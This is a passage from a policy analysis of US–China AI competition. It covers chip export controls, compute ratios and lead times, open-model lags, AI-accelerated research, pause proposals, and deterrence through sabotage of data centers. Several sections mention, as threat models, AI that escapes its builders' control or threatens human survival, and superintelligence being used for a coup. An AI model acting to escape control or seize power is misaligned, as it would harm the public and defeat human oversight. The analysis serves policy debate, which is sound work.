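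Chinese chipmakers cannot buy the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns. They can make advanced chips with older machines, but this takes more steps and produces more defective chips. Memory may be an even tighter limit. Without foreign memory, Huawei's output could be equal to only around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028, according to Epoch AI. Huawei's output could still be growing. If Nvidia's output grew 3.3-fold a year and Huawei's went from 4% of Nvidia's to 1% over two years, Huawei's output would have nearly tripled.

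Aschenbrenner saw both weak points. He called the quantity of 7-nanometer chips a critical open question, and he was surprised that the United States had not restricted high-bandwidth memory. BIS restricted it six months later, which is one reason his warning now looks too pessimistic. He also suggested that China could reserve all its 7-nanometer capacity for AI and import other kinds of chips, but this would not have solved the memory shortage.

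Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, built with the company's Ascend chips, has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, according to Cottier (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*. That is roughly 80,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, depending on which November figure for Colossus 2 is used, and about as much as the largest American site had in September 2024. So 7-nanometer chips were good enough for a large cluster, as Aschenbrenner expected, but China has had trouble producing enough of them for a cluster on the scale he imagined, and its plentiful electricity does not remove that limit.

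Controls on manufacturing equipment and memory may have done more than controls on finished chips. Smugglers can move a server in a truck, but a lithography machine is as large as a bus and needs regular servicing by its maker's engineers.

### The case for selling chips to China

Nvidia and its supporters in government argue that denial could backfire. Chinese developers who write software for Nvidia's chips come to depend on American technology. A ban gives them a reason to make Huawei's chips work instead, and could eventually win Huawei customers in other countries. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said in July 2025 that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology.

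China's leaders can see the danger of depending on American chips, and they control imports. They restricted purchases of the H200 even after the United States had approved sales, and by August domestic chips were taking over the Chinese market, according to James. Dependence would give the United States leverage only if it were willing to cut off supplies later, and by then Chinese companies could have several years' worth of American chips.

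The sellers also point out that Chinese revenue pays for research that keeps American chipmakers ahead. This mattered more when Nvidia had chips to spare. Its quarterly revenue doubled in the year to October 2026, and it assumes no Chinese revenue from data center computing in its forecast for the next quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). As long as other customers will buy every chip, selling to China adds little to Nvidia's research budget. But if the fall in AI shares turned into a bust, China might become the only large buyer left for some chips. Selling to China would then resemble the milder case in the earlier example, where the ratio falls from 5 to 3.3.

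The best argument for selling Nvidia chips to China is that they would take customers and revenue from Huawei, slowing the growth of China's domestic industry. But Huawei can probably sell all the AI chips it can make, as long as chipmaking equipment and memory limit its output. In that case, imports add to China's compute without reducing domestic production. The argument would be stronger once Chinese factories could meet more of the demand, because lost sales would then leave less money for expansion.

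Anthropic supports tighter controls and warns that China could overtake the United States "on the back of American compute". It competes with Chinese labs and needs the same chips, so it has a commercial interest in tighter controls, just as Nvidia has one in looser controls. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gives a reason for controls that does not depend on keeping Chinese models behind. It predicted that Chinese models would match American ones within the year, but argued that the United States could still get more economic benefit from AI because it had far more chips to run it on. A larger compute advantage may or may not also keep American models months ahead.

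### Dependence on Taiwan

Domestic buildout and chip export denial both depend on factories in Taiwan. TSMC makes the world's best AI chips, and 何 reports that nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan. TSMC also makes advanced wafers in Arizona, but it has had to send AI chips back to Taiwan for packaging.

This concentration makes denial practical. According to AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, TSMC is within the American sphere of influence because it relies on equipment from the United States and its allies. The US government can therefore cut off most of China's supply by controlling what TSMC sells.

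But the same factories in Taiwan supply the American clusters. Aschenbrenner compared this to most of the world's uranium being in Berlin in 1960. He noted that some analysts expected China to be ready to invade Taiwan by 2027, the year he gave for AGI.

A war or blockade that stopped TSMC's exports would cut off most of America's chip supply and most of China's, both legal and smuggled. The ratio of American to Chinese compute would barely change at first, because each side would keep the chips it already had, but it would drift down as Chinese factories kept producing chips. Suppose the United States had 38 million H100-equivalents when supplies stopped and China had 5 million, a ratio of 7.6. If China made another million a year and no American chips wore out, the ratio would fall to 5.4 after two years. In practice, American chips would wear out and be hard to replace.

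China would still suffer badly. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in the semiconductor supply chain. That figure covers the whole economy, including factories that need imported chips for ordinary products. Such broad exposure may discourage China from starting a war, but it does not mean that China's AI developers would lose more than American ones. American developers receive most of the AI chips that Taiwan packages, so a plan to keep multiplying their compute every year would be among the first things to fail.

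## Whether more compute yields a lasting lead

The strategy assumes that a country with far more chips than its rival will stay ahead long enough to use the advantage. Whether it does depends on how fast AI improves and how much the rival can achieve with fewer chips.

### From a compute ratio to a lead

If capability depends on effective compute, the time a rival needs to reach the leader's current level is

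lead in years = log₁₀(effective-compute ratio) ÷ yearly growth in orders of magnitude.

The length of a lead depends on the rival's growth rate, since the rival has to do the catching up. A tenfold advantage is one order of magnitude, so a rival growing at Aschenbrenner's trend of one order of magnitude a year would need 12 months to reach the leader's current level, or six months if it grew twice as fast.

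| Effective-compute ratio | Lead at 1 order of magnitude a year | Lead at 2 a year | Lead at 5 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 6.5 months | 3.3 months | 1.3 months |
| 7 | 10 months | 5 months | 2 months |
| 10 | 12 months | 6 months | 2.4 months |
| 100 | 24 months | 12 months | 4.8 months |
| 10,000 | 48 months | 24 months | 9.6 months |

At the end of 2025, the five leading American developers together had 3.5 times as much compute as OpenAI, and the United States had roughly 5 to 7 times as much as China. The last column uses the pace Aschenbrenner expects once AI does AI research.

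To double its lead, a country has to square the ratio of its compute to its rival's. Going from a sevenfold to a 49-fold advantage at the end of 2025 would have taken nearly 100 million H100-equivalents, about five times as many as chipmakers had delivered worldwide.

Faster progress shortens the lead in time but leaves the gap in capability as wide as before. If AI improves by two orders of magnitude a year instead of one, a six-month lead contains as much improvement as a 12-month lead did. A cyberattack that takes days would work just as well with the shorter lead, but the leader would have half as much time to build weapons, train troops or pause to make AI safe.

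However, the rival may not speed up when the leader does. Suppose the leader is tenfold ahead, both sides grow by one order of magnitude a year, and the leader's AI then becomes good enough at research to double its pace. The rival reaches the same point a year later, when the leader is a hundredfold ahead. The rival's pace now doubles too, so it needs another year to reach the leader's current level. The lead is still a year, but the ratio has grown from 10 to 100. If the rival had sped up at the same time as the leader, the lead would have fallen to six months.

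### What algorithmic secrets are worth

A lab's secrets can give it a longer lead than extra chips. Aschenbrenner thought American labs' secrets might soon be as valuable as having 10 to 100 times more compute. At the growth rate he assumed, that is a lead of one to two years, compared with about 10 months for a sevenfold advantage in chips.

The claim also assumes a lot about Chinese researchers. Aschenbrenner estimates that better algorithms add half an order of magnitude a year, so a factor of 10 to 100 equals two to four years of algorithmic progress. Chinese labs would have to fall that far behind without leaks, even though they make discoveries of their own.

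If the leader has seven times the chips and methods ten times as efficient, the ratio of effective compute is 70 and the lead is 22 months. A rival that obtains the methods cuts the lead to 10 months without buying more chips. It could steal them, read them in a published paper, hire someone who knows them, or work them out once a competitor's product shows that a capability is possible.

A lagging developer can also narrow the gap through distillation, which means training on a rival's outputs. But it will struggle to overtake the rival's model this way, and it cannot distill a model that the rival never lets outsiders use.

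Reasoning models are a good test of how long a secret lasts. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for succeeding at practice tasks.

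OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024 but did not publish the training method. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, in January 2025 and published its method. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, puts R1's release at 130 days after that of the first proprietary model to match its score. One of the most valuable secrets in the field therefore gave OpenAI a public lead of about four months over DeepSeek, though OpenAI had the method in private for longer.

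### How far Chinese models trail

Most evidence about the gap comes from open-weight models, because many of China's best models are open. For each major open-weight release, Raschka finds the first day a public proprietary model scored at least as high on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the leading model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

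The lag Raschka measures grows every day until the next open release. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4. Earlier flagship models were about two to six months behind at release, with no steady trend since 2024.

Other comparisons use different tests. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks in its Capabilities Index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models by the length of the tasks they can complete. *How far behind are open models?* and Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* each compare results on 17 or 18 benchmarks.

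| Source | Basis | How far open models trail |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Progress Index, December 3, 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Capabilities Index, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks completed, September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Dborin | Average of 18 benchmarks, June 2026 | Just under 5 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 9 public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
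| *How far behind are open models?* | 8 private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

The last two rows suggest that public tests overstate how capable open models are, perhaps because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. Trends on a single index are also a poor guide. Dborin extrapolated one popular index to a gap of zero on December 3, 2026, but Raschka measured a gap of three months that day.

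Some press reports give the gap between US and Chinese AI as a percentage. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10 to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, the Chinese state outlet China Daily put it at around 3% in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). These percentages don't convert into months, because a difference of a few percent could take a week or a year to close. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns of a lag of up to nine months as export controls tighten and American companies crack down on imitation.

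The gap also varies by skill. In July, American and British government testers examined the earlier Kimi K3's cyber capabilities (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). It scored 32.2% overall, while top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026).

If effective compute grows by one order of magnitude a year, a lag of three to five months corresponds to a ratio of only about 2 in effective compute, although the United States has 5 to 7 times as many chips. If it grows by two orders of magnitude a year, the same lag corresponds to a ratio of about 3 to 7, which the difference in chips alone could explain. Neither ratio is large enough for American methods to also be 10 to 100 times as efficient. Aschenbrenner could reply that he predicted this would happen if labs failed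 to protect their secrets.

The comparison has two weaknesses. First, countries do not train models, and American chips are divided among several developers and their customers. Second, public models don't show the full lead, because labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private, as Raschka notes.

Even among American companies, more chips do not guarantee a better model. Amazon is one of the world's five largest owners of AI compute, but its Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was about three months behind Moonshot's. Most of Amazon's chips serve cloud customers, however, so Ergo may have had only a small share of them. In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026), Nathan Lambert was surprised that closed labs had not pulled further ahead, given how much more compute they had. He thought they might do so by training continuously on feedback from their users.

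### Whether AI research is speeding up

The growth rate in the formula may be rising. From August to October 2026, staff from the evaluator METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was accelerating the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

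According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that scores on its main measure, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analyzing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI. If METR is right, a lab can double its pace through better research, without the larger clusters a national project would provide.

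Outsiders cannot fully check this finding. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers. The estimate also drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from every developer. METR suggested that its measure might understate Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than competitors do.

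The blogger nostalgebraist offers a simpler explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. Each lab's pace of progress roughly doubled once, OpenAI's in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's in late 2025. Anthropic's jump could therefore be the same gain from reinforcement learning, arriving later. METR agrees that causes other than AI assistance probably mattered in late 2025, so the dispute is mainly about what has kept the pace high since then. METR's evidence on that point is redacted.

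*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyzes 13 OpenAI models that the company tested on its own unpublished code. The models' loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward, seven times as fast. But in *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Once it solved the problem, it could apply two years of research and a stock of underused compute at the same time. On this account, compute contributed a great deal to the acceleration, but only after OpenAI had pretraining methods that worked at scale.

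### Whether automated research makes compute count for more

Even if AI can speed up research without more training compute, that research still needs chips. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that researchers find better methods by combining their own labor with experiments, which also use compute.

Suppose hardware and methods each contribute half an order of magnitude a year. If hardware's contribution stays the same, doubling the total from one to two requires methods to contribute 1.5, three times as much as before. In Cotra's simple model, labor and experiment compute matter equally, and the pace of discovery grows with the square root of each. To triple the pace with no extra chips for experiments, a lab needs 3² = 9 times as much labor. New ideas also get harder to find, so Cotra estimates that Anthropic now needs roughly 10 times as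 much. The company's staff informally reported about 12.

When people do the research, a lab with seven times the chips but the same number of staff makes discoveries about 2.6 times (√7) as fast. When AI does the research, the extra chips also run seven times as many AI researchers, so the lab has seven times as much of both inputs, chips and researchers, and makes discoveries seven times as fast.

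Using AI researchers instead of human ones could enormously change the value of compute. Suppose the rival's methods improve by half an order of magnitude a year, both sides' chip stocks grow at the same rate, and no ideas leak. After a year, a sevenfold lead in effective compute would grow to about 46-fold with human researchers and about 7,000-fold with AI researchers. The AI-researcher result is the best argument for a compute-heavy national project, and it depends on the secrecy that such a project would promise.

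If the model were right about human researchers, the gap between American and Chinese AI should have widened rapidly since 2024, but it has stayed at a few months. Ideas must have spread, or extra experiments must have added much less than the model's square root implies. The same could happen with AI researchers, who might spend much of their time duplicating work or waiting for a long training run to finish.

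Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that there is no obvious obstacle to further acceleration. METR likewise observed no bottlenecks, though Anthropic redacted its analysis of them. By itself, the absence of observed bottlenecks shows only that Anthropic has not hit a limit yet.

### A rival that uses less compute well

A country that trails at the frontier could still gain as much from AI as the leader if it used good models more widely. Mozilla found that either an open or a closed model was good enough for tasks shorter than eight hours. The best open model cost about 60% as much as the leading closed model.

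China also has many developers to drive prices down. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading American frontier developers against dozens of strong Chinese labs. Zhou (2026), in *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms*, cites a company survey as evidence that China is doing well with AI in the physical world, such as factories and robots.

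The work that only the best model can do is often the most valuable. Interconnects describes open models as perpetually catching up, because closed models keep making new tasks possible. Using a model widely also takes chips, so a country with few chips has to choose between serving its businesses and training the next model.

How much a lead in frontier AI matters depends on what it is used for. In manufacturing or office work, being four months behind means China goes without somewhat better tools for four months. But if the first country to find a way to disable its enemy's nuclear forces could do so immediately, a four-month lead could matter more than anything else. Aschenbrenner's case for the project relies on a decisive advantage like this. Cheap, widely used models do little to counter such an advantage unless they also help a country defend itself.

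### Spending a lead on safety

After the six-month safety pause that Aschenbrenner has in mind, a project that started two years ahead would still be 18 months ahead, while one that started two months ahead would have fallen behind. If compute grows tenfold a year, a two-year lead requires 100 times as much compute as the rival has, and a two-month lead requires only 1.5 times as much. The public gap of three to five months is much closer to two months than to two years.

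If China also had automated researchers and advanced by five orders of magnitude a year, even a hundredfold compute advantage would give the leader less than five months, too short for the planned pause. His plan therefore works best if the leader can automate research and its rival cannot, so stolen weights or methods are again a greater danger than a few million more Chinese chips.

The leading country might refuse to pause even if it had enough time, because it cannot tell how close its rival is. Suppose officials think China is probably five months behind but see a 20% chance that it is only two months behind. A three-month pause would then carry a 20% risk of losing the lead. Officials who believed that superintelligence would be decisive might find that risk unacceptable, even if continuing was also dangerous. If they followed Kuiken's advice to assume that China could be further ahead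 than anyone thought, no lead would seem long enough to allow a pause.

There is also no agreement on when a pause should end. Researchers who find a new problem in month five will want more time, and officials who wanted a race will ask why the project stopped. A project would have a better chance of keeping its promise if it decided in advance how long to pause and which tests to use for resuming.

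Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes giving up a smaller part of the lead through regulation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he called for slower gains in capability so that work on preventing harm could keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he still rejected a full stop, writing that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He wants the United States to keep its export controls while seeking agreements with China on AI safety.

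His November plan would require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside companies. It would also impose a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a developer could use a much more capable model to improve later ones. The labs would remain separate companies, so the plan would not need the merger that Aschenbrenner's plan depends on.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, modeled the rule's effect. Even if the rule took effect in January 2027 and covered every improvement, it would delay full automation of AI research by a median of about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Only the first delay would be shorter than the three-month gap that Raschka measured.

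Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment and is also delaying one pretraining run by six weeks. Lifland estimates that the wait, if it lasted, would postpone full automation of AI research by about two weeks, but that the pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods in the meantime.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that labs adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss. Each lab would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea but noted that loss does not capture reinforcement learning. A lab could stay under the limit and still make its models much more capable, as OpenAI did between GPT-4o and o3.

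Lifland thinks that reducing the risks to a very low level would take many years of slower development, and that the American lead is much shorter than that. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed, he would have the United States continue as slowly as it could without losing to China. The American pace would then depend on China's progress, and the less each side could see of the other's work, the faster the United States would feel it had to go.

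## How rivals might respond

How long a lead lasts also depends on how the rival responds. Plans for a national AGI project assume that China will race to build AGI no matter what the United States does, and that the project would not make China race harder. They also assume that China would let the project finish, and that a clear American lead would get China to agree to terms.

### Whether China is racing to AGI

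The congressional commission that recommended the project offered little evidence about Chinese work on AGI. Its 2024 report called the United States and China "neck and neck", with the leader varying by technology, according to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*. The same article says the report described AI as central to China's military plans and found that China published more AI research articles than the United States. Both claims suggest that China takes AI seriously, but they could equally be true of a country with no interest in AGI.

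Commissioner Jacob Helberg nevertheless told Reuters that China was racing toward AGI. The journalist Garrison Lovely searched the commission's nearly 800-page report for support and found only a handful of mentions of AGI, all in passages recommending the American project. He also examined an often-quoted Chinese plan from 2017, whose goals were world leadership in AI by 2030 and a domestic AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan. Market forecasts for China were already close to that figure, so he read the plan as ordinary industrial policy. He compared the commission's claim to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more missiles than the United States, although it had four intercontinental missiles and the United States had dozens.

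A plan from 2017 is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders privately wanted in 2024, and Lovely did not claim to know. His stronger point is that a commission whose job is to look for Chinese threats published no evidence of this one.

Most of the evidence from 2026 also suggests that the Chinese government has other priorities. Chan (2026), a China specialist at Brookings, told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers do not aim for AGI and want to use AI as a general-purpose technology. In September, *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) described officials as intent on spreading AI through every level of the economy while keeping control of it.

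*Two Loops* (2026), a paper by researchers at the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, argues that Chinese manufacturers use open models to generate industrial data, which gives China an advantage that depends less and less on the best chips. It warns that even successful controls on training compute might not prevent this. A larger American training cluster would not prevent it either.

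The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) is more hawkish. In its November report, it describes open-weight models as a deliberate Chinese strategy, backed by state policy and capital, to make other countries dependent. It compares them to the cheap Huawei equipment that rural American phone companies kept buying after Congress had warned against it. But none of the report's five main findings is that China has a program to reach AGI first.

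Spending is harder to interpret. Chinese companies invest far less in AI than American ones, but they have less capital and cannot freely buy the best chips, so they might spend no more even if they were racing as hard as they could.

The Chinese government's restrictions on buying Nvidia's H200 are more revealing. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) notes that Chinese policymakers have strong incentives to build a fully self-reliant chip supply chain. That goal makes sense for the 2030s, but a government that expected superintelligence within two or three years, and thought it would be decisive, would probably have taken every chip it could get.

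Some Chinese companies are more ambitious than the state. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* finds that most developers are competing on efficiency, adoption and physical products, but the heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about AGI. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Zhipu, another leading lab, wants its next model to be "fully self-training". It also suggests that Chinese AI companies have begun to take AGI seriously, but not yet superintelligence.

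Official concern about superintelligence has grown too. On November 16, 2026, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI whose goals threaten human survival. The journal did not call for slower development, and some readers took the warning as its own view rather than a change of policy. Still, the warning makes it harder to argue that Chinese leaders are unaware of the idea.

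*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) concludes that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. It finds neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and Chinese labs still publish the weights of many of their best models. Although a secret program could exist, the public evidence is that some Chinese companies want AGI but the government has not made it a national goal, and an American project might lead the government to do so.

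### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the usual reasons for racing to superintelligence are also reasons to expect a war over it. They accept these reasons without trying to prove them, and ask what a rival would do if it believed them too.

1. **Superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage.** This requires a sudden leap in capability, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress. It also requires a way to defeat a rival's nuclear deterrent.
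2. **Governments understand this and put their own survival first.** Otherwise China would have no reason to race, and the United States would have no Chinese project to beat.
3. **A rival would therefore see an American project as a threat to its existence.** Losing the race would leave it permanently at the mercy of the United States.
4. **The rival would have to act before the project succeeded.** If it could still deter the United States afterward, superintelligence would not have been decisive.

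A full-scale attack on the United States would be suicidal, but Katzke and Futerman think a rival might risk a limited one. If it expected to destroy enough of the project to erase the American lead, and thought the fighting would stay contained, it might prefer that risk to certain subordination. They cite a war game in which countries falling behind regularly resorted to direct military conflict. The results of a war game depend heavily on its rules and players, so this is weak evidence about real governments.

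They consider three ways to avoid the danger. China might not realize what superintelligence means, but then the United States would have no race to win. The United States might hide its progress, but the clusters are too big and employ too many people to be hidden. Or China might hold back from attacking because it thought it could win the race, but the race would then have to be very close, leaving no time for the safety pause Aschenbrenner wants.

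The argument also implies that the security measures the project would need could make an attack more likely. China has less reason to attack if it can keep up by stealing the project's weights and methods. If security stops the theft, force becomes China's main remaining way to avoid losing.

Katzke and Futerman see two more dangers that would exist even without a war. An AI system that no army or other AI system could match would probably come from extremely rapid progress, which would leave the least time to learn how to control it. Whoever controlled it would also have the same overwhelming power over other Americans as over China, which would make a coup much easier.

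The best reply is that governments form beliefs gradually and at different times. American officials could reasonably start a project because they expected China to recognize the importance of superintelligence in two years. A rival's unawareness would then be a reason to start early, although Katzke and Futerman treat it as a reason not to race. Officials who saw a one-in-five chance that superintelligence would be decisive might also fund a project as insurance but be unwilling to risk nuclear war to stop another country's.

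Rendall and colleagues, who oppose a race, also doubt that preventive war is likely. They expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and find it hard to imagine a government attacking a nuclear power over seemingly harmless activity. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. But they think a government might risk war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed.

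If Chinese leaders are too unsure about superintelligence to attack, they are probably also too unsure to race at full speed, which weakens the case for hurrying. But the project itself might end their doubts. Its advocates have published their hopes for it, including the "eternal 1991" that Dario Amodei wrote about in 2024, a lasting version of America's dominance at the end of the Cold War. A Chinese official who read this alongside news that the American labs were merging would have good reason to ask for more money and chips.

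American companies are already building AI as fast as they can, so the project would not start the competition. If the government merged them, it would add about a year's growth to the leading lab's compute and declare a national purpose. China could dismiss the extra compute as commercial growth more easily than it could dismiss the declaration.

### When mutual restraint makes sense

Supporters of a race often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman call it a trust dilemma, in which each would hold back if it trusted the other to do the same. They illustrate this with invented payoffs, shown for one country in the table.

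| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 10 | 0 |
| Country races | 2 | 1 |

(Their own table lists the two unequal payoffs in the opposite of the usual order. This one follows their description.)

If *p* is the probability that the rival holds back, a country that holds back can expect 10*p*, and one that races can expect 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better when

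10*p* > 1 + *p*, so *p* > 1/9, or about 11%.

With these numbers, even poor verification would sustain an agreement. But the result depends heavily on the 2, the value of racing while the other side holds back.

| Value of racing alone | Confidence needed to hold back |
|---|---|
| 2 | 11% |
| 8 | 33% |
| 9.5 | 67% |
| More than 10 | No level is enough |

In the last row, the trust dilemma has become a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman put the value of racing alone very low because they think the winner could still lose control of its AI or lose its democracy. Someone who expects the United States to avoid both, and who fears Chinese domination above all, would put it much higher. The disagreement is mostly about how dangerous superintelligence would be to the country that built it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also uses a formal model to argue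 that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about verification because they expect a superintelligence project to need enormous data centers and to look different from civilian AI. Such a project would still need enormous data centers, but by late 2026 it was doubtful that it would look different. The same clusters trained commercial models, served customers and ran AI research, so an inspector would have to examine the work running on them, which is what labs and governments most want to hide. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that training across many sites, or better algorithms, would make verification harder.

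### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect great powers to sabotage any AI project that seemed likely to give one country lasting dominance. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI when they wrote. They think the threat of sabotage could stop such projects from starting, and they call this deterrence mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear standoff known as mutual assured destruction. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* summarizes the threats as ranging from cyberattacks on data centers to physical strikes on computing and energy infrastructure.

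Hendrycks and colleagues oppose a Manhattan Project for superintelligence partly because it would be an easy target. They still want the United States to compete in AI and to keep advanced chips away from terrorists.

Large clusters matter to the idea because rivals can only threaten a site they can find. They can watch a gigawatt site being built, and its owner cannot move it, so they have time to object and make threats before it is finished. If a few hundred chips in an ordinary office were enough for superintelligence, rivals would have no obvious target.

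Consolidating compute would make a rival's threat to disable it more effective. Disabling one company's cluster today would leave several other American labs at work. But a merged project that followed the strictest security rules might have to train its best model at a single site, and losing that site could set the whole country back. Spreading training across several sites would make the project harder to stop but harder to guard against spies.

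Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out in *Against racing to AGI* that if frontier projects became very hard to hack or covertly sabotage, deterrence would rest entirely on the threat of missile attack, which they call dangerously unstable. Better security could then push a rival from a deniable, limited response toward open war.

The deterrent also depends on knowing when a project has become dangerous. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says stability would require each side to have enough visibility into the other's work and the ability to sabotage it. Satellites can show that a cluster exists, but not whether it is being used to serve customers or automate AI research. Even METR's 11-week study inside Anthropic did not settle how much AI was speeding up research there. A foreign intelligence agency would usually have much less information. It might fail to act in time,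 or attack a project that was years from superintelligence.

Sabotage is hard to attribute, which causes problems for both sides. Large training runs also fail for ordinary reasons, so a project might not know that it had been sabotaged, or might blame the wrong country. A hidden attack can delay a project, but its leaders won't learn from it that racing brings punishment. To deter them, the attacker has to reveal itself, which risks retaliation.

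Escalation is the most serious objection. A threat to retaliate for a nuclear attack is believable partly because everyone would recognize the attack. Progress toward superintelligence, by contrast, comes in small steps, and no single step may seem worth a war. If a cyberattack fails, the attacker must either give up or do something more violent. Iran's strikes on Gulf data centers showed that a country at war will attack such sites. But those sites were in third countries and Iran had no nuclear weapons, so the strikes are weak evidence of whether China would attack a data center in Texas.

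Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply to critics that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned its lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. They argue that states will be tempted to sabotage rivals whether or not anyone recommends it, and that governments can only reduce the danger. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest stating in advance which actions would bring which response, allowing inspections, and building large data centers away from cities.

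Those who expect rivals to try sabotage may be right, even if critics are right that it would not reliably deter anyone. That would be the worst combination for a national project, because attacks would make war more likely without stopping the race.

### The offer from a position of strength

Aschenbrenner hopes to end the race with a deal. Once the United States is clearly going to win, he wants it to promise China and other adversaries not to interfere in their affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence with them. In return, they would accept safety rules and a nonproliferation regime, under which they would not build superintelligence of their own. He expects them to agree because they would have no better option.

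He knows that the period before the deal would be dangerous. He worries that superintelligence would give both sides strong reasons to strike first, because even a brief advantage could be decisive. One purpose of the offer is to prevent a last, desperate military attempt to stop the American project.

The timing is therefore very difficult. If the United States makes the offer too early, China may still think it can win. But China's reasons to attack grow stronger as the American lead becomes clearer, which is when the two sides would have to negotiate. The public gap between the two countries' models is only three to five months, so there would be little time to agree on inspections, let alone carry them out.

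China would also have to believe the promise. With overwhelming superiority, the United States could guarantee noninterference one year and break the guarantee the next, and by then China would have given up its only means of enforcing it. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI might help countries make binding commitments. That would help a great deal, but both sides would need to trust the method before either had superintelligence, and nobody has yet shown one that works.

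The closest historical precedent is the Baruch Plan, which failed. The United States proposed it in 1946, when it was the only country with atomic bombs. Under the plan, an international authority would control atomic energy, and the United States would then give up its weapons. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to disarm first and rejected the plan. It tested its own bomb in 1949, helped by secrets stolen from the Manhattan Project. A lead in superintelligence might give a country more power over its rivals than a small stock of atomic bombs, but that would also make the country's promises harder to trust.

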